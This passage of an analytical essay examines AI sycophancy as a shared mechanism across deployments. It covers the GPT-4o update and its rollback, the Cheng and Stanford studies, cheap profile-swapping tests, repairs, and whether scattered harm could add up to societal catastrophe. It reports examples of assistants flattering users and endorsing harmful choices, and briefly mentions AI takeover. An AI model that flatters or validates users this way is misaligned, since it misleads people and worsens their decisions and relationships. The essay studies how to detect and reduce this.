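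A model that had always been sycophantic and was less gushing would give users neither clue. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants for their impressions, 7 percent of those who had talked to the sycophantic model and 8 percent of those who had talked to the disapproving one described their model as objective or unbiased. Stanford University gives an example of a model approving of someone without sounding flattering. A user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the behavior, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a real wish to understand the relationship.

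So the premise holds better for quiet, long-standing failures than for abrupt ones. OpenAI's accounts contain no estimate of how many people the update harmed. If the update led even one in 100,000 weekly users to do something seriously damaging (an invented rate), 5,000 people would have done so in less than a week. The details would have differed from person to person, and few of them would have known about the others.

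### Finding the failure

A company that searches its logs for a repeated wrong answer will find some shared failures. If an assistant tells thousands of users that the same mushroom is safe to eat, that answer will appear repeatedly in the logs. But the search would miss an assistant that tells one user his suspicions about his wife are justified, tells another that her boss deserves the angry email, and tells a third to quit his job tomorrow. Sorting complaints by subject has the same weakness, because the three cases go to three different staff members, each of whom sees a single odd conversation.

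Testing one question under many profiles, as PRISK did, can expose the pattern before anyone complains. If a question has two possible answers, 20 profiles might be split evenly between them. A model that ignored the profiles and gave either answer with equal probability would have a one in 2<sup>20</sup> chance, or about one in a million, of matching all 20.

Weak sycophancy takes more profiles to find, but not many. Suppose that a model gives the first answer to 60 percent of the users who favor it and to 40 percent of those who favor the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about

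*n* = 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94

profiles on each side. That is fewer than 200 conversations, to find a tendency that could affect hundreds of millions of people. The test is this cheap because the deployments share a mechanism. A tester who had to find a separate fault in each one would need to examine them all.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a model can contradict what users say and still tell them what they want to hear. If someone writes, "I think I did something wrong," a sycophantic model may reply that they did nothing wrong, which is the same answer it would give someone who claimed to have done nothing wrong. A tester who swapped only the stated opinion would get the same answer for both users and conclude that the model had a fixed view. To catch this kind of sycophancy, the tester also has to present the story as told by the other person in the conflict.

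A good test also doesn't help if nobody thinks to run it. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding sycophancy to its pre-release tests, but sycophancy is only one mechanism. A model might also fail users depending on their age, illness or language, and testing it with profiles that differ only in opinion would not reveal any of these failures.

### One repair for everyone

A shared mechanism spreads repairs as well as failures. OpenAI changed one system prompt and then one set of weights, without having to find the people whose anger its model had fueled or work out what the model had told each of them. If the same number of bad answers had come from millions of unrelated faults, no single change could have stopped them.

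Whether such a repair reaches every deployment depends on how the deployments differ. When a company replaces the underlying model, assistants that differ only in context, such as profiles and memories, keep that context and all get the new behavior. Separately fine-tuned copies may not, and a company can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A repair also doesn't help anyone who has already sent the email or quit the job.

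The rollback reversed the sudden increase in sycophancy, but a good deal of sycophancy probably remained. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, several months before the faulty update. When it took a clear position in response to general requests for advice, it endorsed the user 91.3 percent of the time. GPT-5, released a few months after the rollback, did so 90.9 percent of the time. These models are now old, and endorsement is often deserved. But the public complaints were about the extra flattery during one week in April, and a company that judges success by whether complaints stop could leave the older, less noticeable sycophancy unfixed.

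A smaller intervention might affect the shared mechanism. Stanford University reports that telling a model to begin its answer with the words "wait a minute" makes it more critical. An operator could quickly add such an instruction to every deployment. However, the prompt that Wang and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy, but not to the level of an assistant that knows nothing about its user.

In its first account, OpenAI also wrote that a single default can't suit everyone and promised to let users choose among several personalities. This might make the assistants' outputs more varied, but it wouldn't reduce sycophancy if all the personalities deferred to their users. People who like agreement might also choose the most agreeable one.

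### Is scattered harm a catastrophe?

A critic could accept all four premises and still object that the result is not a catastrophe, because a million slightly overconfident people would make the world worse but would not end it.

The objection confuses how severe the harm is with how it is distributed. Smoking kills millions of people a year, in different places and at different times. If a sycophantic assistant led one in a thousand of its billion users to their deaths, a million people would die, and it would be odd to deny that this was a catastrophe because the causes of death differed. So harm isn't minor just because it is scattered. But the measured harms are nowhere near this severe, which is a problem for the additive argument. A half-point drop in willingness to repair a relationship may matter a great deal when it happens to hundreds of millions of people, but it does not add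 up to deaths.

"Catastrophe" can also mean damage from which a society can't recover, and the objection is stronger under this definition. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause such damage. A decisive catastrophe follows from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a system that nobody can control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken economic and political institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have survived. If an accumulative catastrophe is possible, a shared mechanism with scattered effects could contribute to it without any single dramatic failure.

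The strongest reply is that harms can add up without accumulating. To find the total harm of the past ten years, one adds all of it together, including the quarrels that ended long ago. A collapse depends on how much damage exists at one time, and people are repairing damage all the while. They make new friends, learn to distrust their assistants, and change doctors. Suppose that new damage of 1 unit arrives every month and a share δ of the existing damage heals:

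*D*<sub>next month</sub> = (1 − δ) × *D*<sub>this month</sub> + 1

The damage levels off as it approaches 1/δ. If 20 percent of it heals each month (δ = 0.2), it never exceeds 5 units. If only 2 percent heals (δ = 0.02), it rises towards 50. A society that breaks down at 20 units never does so in the first case but does after 26 months in the second, although the assistants do the same amount of harm each month in both cases.

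So the disagreement depends on how quickly damage heals as well as how much harm is done. This makes the experiments on quarrels more relevant than their effect sizes suggest, because the sycophantic model made people less willing to repair the damage. If that effect lasts and extends beyond private quarrels, sycophancy both adds damage and slows the healing of damage from other causes. That is a big assumption, since the evidence consists of what people said they intended to do a few minutes after one conversation.

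*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) supports the critic in part. It draws four criteria for systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: the scale of the harm, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and connections through which failures can spread. Sycophancy clearly meets the first, because so many people use the same few models. Whether it meets the second is unknown. On the third, a death or a lost career is irreversible for the person, but a society can usually recover from a great many such losses.

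On the fourth, Cheng and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop. Users like agreement and rate it highly, training on those ratings makes the next model more agreeable, and people come to rely on the assistant in place of friends who might disagree with them. The GPT-4o update is evidence for the middle of this loop, since user ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI intervened within days, which is evidence that the loop can be broken.

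The same paper treats the wide adoption of one model as itself a source of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that if a leading language model has a bias that affects hiring, lending and the moderation of online posts, the bias can threaten the integrity of whole institutions. The outputs differ (a rejected applicant, a refused loan, a deleted post), but they may harm the same groups of people, and together they may damage the trust on which the institutions depend. These shared effects make the case a stronger example of how scattered failures could become collective harm than sycophancy in private quarrels.

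### What evidence of accumulation would look like

Researchers could test the healing model's predictions. If 20 percent of the damage heals each month, total damage reaches 93 percent of its final level within a year and then barely grows. If 2 percent heals, total damage is only about a fifth of its final level after a year and is still growing. A company could give one randomly chosen group of users a less sycophantic assistant for a year and ask both groups every month about their friendships, their lawsuits and how often they had changed their minds. A gap between the groups that kept widening while use of the assistants stayed constant would be evidence of accumulation, and one that opened in the first weeks and then stayed the same would be evidence against it.

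Returning everyone to the same assistant afterwards would be just as informative. Half of the gap would disappear in about three months at the faster rate of healing, and in nearly three years at the slower one. OpenAI's rollback was an uncontrolled version of this experiment, but users had the faulty model for so few days that little could have built up.

Even a lasting gap between the two groups would show only that individuals accumulate harm. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about institutions, so supporting it also requires signs of damage among people who don't use assistants. Mediators might find that fewer disputes settle, including disputes in which neither side had asked an AI for advice. A town with heavy use of sycophantic assistants might take longer to recover from a factory closure than a similar town without it. Such comparisons are hard because places with heavy AI use also differ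 from others in income, age and much else. They will get harder as assistants spread and fewer places remain where hardly anyone uses one.
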